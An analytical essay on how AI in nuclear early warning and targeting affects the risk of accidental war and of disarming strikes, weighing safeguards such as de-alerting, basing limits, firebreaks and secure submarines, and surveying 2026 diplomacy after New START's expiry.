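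The best evidence that any of these measures works would come from the state it is meant to reassure. If basing limits calm Russian planners, writers in Russian journals should worry less about having only five minutes' warning, and Russia should depend less on launching before its silos are hit. A reassured China would have less reason to keep its missiles ready to fire on warning.

### Why software is so hard to inspect

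A ban on using AI to find missile launchers would address the fear of being disarmed most directly, but it would be almost impossible to verify. The program that finds a launcher in a satellite image may also count tanks or fuel trucks, and an analyst can retrain it to find something else by giving it new examples. A state could show inspectors one version and run another. It would also have good reason to keep inspectors out, because anyone who studied the program could learn how to fool it.

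Kimball's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting might reduce both risks, since planners could neither act on AI's mistakes about targets nor use AI to redirect warheads at moving launchers. But here, too, the rival would have no way to confirm that they had complied. Saltini and Pan likewise think detailed rules would be "exceedingly difficult to verify with an intangible technology like AI".

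Large equipment is easier to count than software. Other states can see satellites in orbit, launchers at a base and submarines at a pier. A drone network for wide-area submarine searches would probably be hard to hide too, since Stefanick estimates that it would take 100,000 drones. An agreement could therefore limit the sensors and weapons that tracking software needs. But it would miss a sudden improvement in the software a state uses to analyze data it already has.

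Limits on sensors also have a drawback, because the satellites that might find a mobile launcher also help to verify arms-control agreements, and some may help to warn of an attack. States could reduce this problem by letting a rival count their launchers without being able to track them. For example, they could display launchers at their garrisons on agreed days, then disperse them without revealing their routes.

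### When one safeguard weakens another

Several safeguards affect both risks, sometimes in opposite directions.

| Safeguard | Effect on malfunction | Effect on fear of being disarmed | Sign that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-control pledge | Rules out automatic launch but not bad information | None | Crews catch planted errors |
| Fail-safe review | Finds faults before a crisis | Little | The government fixes what reviewers find |
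| Missiles off alert | Gives time to disprove an alarm | Raises it where most missiles are in silos | Inspectors confirm that missiles cannot launch quickly |
| Faster warning | May add errors | Lowers it for silo forces | Leaders get more time to decide |
| Basing limits | Give more time to check a warning | Lower it | Satellites see no banned launchers |
| Secure submarines | Let leaders wait out an alarm | Lower it for their owner | The owner stops relying on launch on warning |

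Taking missiles off alert means adding a step that delays any launch, such as refitting a part or a warhead. A false alarm of a missile attack remains believable for about half an hour, so a one-hour delay would outlast nearly all false alarms, and a delay of several days would add little protection against them. States would probably put the missiles back on alert in a crisis, but the delay would still help in calm times. In Barrett and colleagues' model, calm periods account for about half of the average risk of inadvertent war, so taking missiles off alert could remove at most about half of that risk.

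Taking silo-based missiles off alert is much safer for a state that already has secure forces elsewhere. A state with 30 percent of its warheads in silos and the rest safely at sea keeps 70 percent even if it loses every silo, while a state with 80 percent in silos keeps only 20 percent. If the second state takes its silo missiles off alert, it gives up its main way of saving them, which is to launch them before they are hit, and its rival can be more confident of destroying them. In a crisis, both sides might race to restore their missiles to alert, and each could mistake the other's haste for preparation to attack.

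How a state takes its missiles off alert also matters. A missile with a switch turned off looks the same from outside as one that is ready to fire, and someone can turn the switch back on in seconds. Inspectors could confirm that warheads were stored in a separate building, but returning them to the missiles would take longer and be easier to notice.

Faster warning appeals to a state with vulnerable silos because the state could launch its missiles before losing them. But it also makes the state more dependent on software when people have the least time to check it. Faster analysis might save a few minutes, but that would make errors easier to catch only if people used the time to check the warning rather than to launch earlier. Armed forces could measure this in exercises by recording how long leaders have to decide before and after the new software is introduced.

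Kimball proposes "firebreaks", automatic barriers that stop a command system from taking steps towards nuclear use without human approval. One firebreak would keep early-warning software physically disconnected from launch authority. This should stop a classifier from triggering a launch by itself, but a person could still pass on the classifier's error in a briefing.

A firebreak could also frighten a state that expects an attack on its leaders. If nobody survives to approve retaliation, the barrier that prevents an accidental launch also prevents a deliberate one. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses the argument that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command while the United States does not. Instead of automating, Russia could use protected deputies and backup communications so that a human could still decide whether to retaliate if the top leader were killed.

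Secure submarines come closest to reducing both risks, because their owner can wait before responding, but they bring new problems. On land, China stores its warheads apart from its missiles, but a submarine must carry armed missiles to be useful on patrol, so its crew has more opportunity to launch without permission. Submarines can also threaten a rival, because a missile fired from close by leaves the rival almost no time to decide what to do. Patrolling farther away would help, but a navy could not prove that it was doing so without revealing where its submarines were.

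### What is possible after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House attributes this mainly to the war in Ukraine and American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough given China's buildup. In May the review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that Trump wants a "new, improved and modernized" treaty that includes China. China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller.

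Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but sets no date for it and does not mention AI. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

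Kimball suggests starting with a freeze on the number of strategic launchers. By his count, the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, China has about 550 including empty silos, and Britain and France have about 96 between them. States could check each other's compliance largely by satellite. Kimball believes a freeze would not weaken anyone's deterrent, but this is less certain for China, which might want more launchers if American missile defences grow or AI tracking improves. A freeze that allowed states to replace silos with submarines would let China protect its forces without adding launchers.

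A more ambitious proposal came from a meeting at the Vatican in July 2026. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people took part, including Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their Rome Declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. It also calls for fail-safe reviews, lower alert levels, more time for decisions and a move away from launch on warning.

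These measures deal mostly with malfunction. The declaration calls for restraint in AI's "most destabilizing applications" but does not name any, though they could include tracking submarines. It also does not explain how states that depend on silos would protect them at lower alert levels. A treaty banning anything "reckless" would also need to define the word. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network called the declaration "a useful starting point" whose practical value would depend on whether governments turned it into rules.

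Perry World House thinks agreements about AI in the nuclear field may be more achievable than traditional arms control. Because armed forces are slow to absorb new technology, an agreement would have years to influence how they use it. Much of the technology is also commercial, so negotiators could refer to standards and testing methods that are already partly public. This argument is stronger for agreements on malfunction than for agreements on tracking, because rivals can discuss how to test software for errors without revealing much, but neither will explain how well it can find the other's submarines.

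In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If a software fault disabled a Chinese warning radar during a crisis, Chinese officers could ask whether the United States was responsible. They would have reason to doubt a denial, since an attacker would also deny responsibility, but honest reports of minor incidents in peacetime would give them some reason to believe it. Regular test calls would show how quickly someone answers.
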